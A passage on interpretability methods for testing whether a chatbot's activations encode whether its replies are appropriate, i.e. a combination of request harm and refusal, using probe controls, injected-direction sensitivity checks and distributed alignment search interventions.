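That combination could still be readable only as a by-product, since language models make many exclusive-ors linearly readable without any obvious use for them. The researcher can compare it with 20 other exclusive-ors whose parts are equally easy to read, such as whether a request was either harmful or mentioned a number, but not both. If there were nothing special about mistakes, the probe for mistakes would beat all 20 controls only about one time in 21. A score in the middle of the controls' range would suggest a by-product.

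If the linear probe instead stays near 50%, the researcher should find out how strong a signal it could have detected. One can add a fixed random direction to the vectors of all the mistakes, weakly at first and then more strongly, and retrain the probe each time. If the probe first succeeds when the added direction is 2% as long as a typical vector, any direction the network itself uses for mistakes is probably weaker than that. The same test works for an autoencoder, which might not give the added direction its own latent even when a probe can easily detect it.

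An intervention can test whether the chatbot uses the concept of an appropriate reply. After each reply, the researcher asks the chatbot whether the request was harmful, whether it refused and whether the reply was appropriate. The researcher then uses distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in the chatbot's activations whose value can be swapped between conversations. If the chatbot uses the concept, swapping this value between a correct reply and a mistake should change only the answer to the third question.

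The most useful pair is a harmful request the chatbot refused and a harmless one it answered. They differ in both p and q, but neither reply is a mistake, so a swap between them should change nothing. If the answers about harm and refusal change, the direction contains p or q, not just their combination. The search should also fail on a copy of the model with random weights.

A successful swap might still connect two unrelated directions, as in the example of gender and verbs. The researcher can check for this by splitting the direction into the part that distinguishes mistakes from correct replies and the remainder, then changing each separately. If only the remainder affects the answer, the chatbot probably doesn't use the direction for mistakes, even though a probe can read it.

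Suppose the quadratic classifier succeeds, the linear probe does no better than the controls and no swap works. The researcher can report that harm and refusal are both readable at this layer, but that there is no sign the chatbot combines them. The chatbot might combine them only when somebody asks whether the reply was appropriate, so the researcher could next examine the activation vectors for that question.
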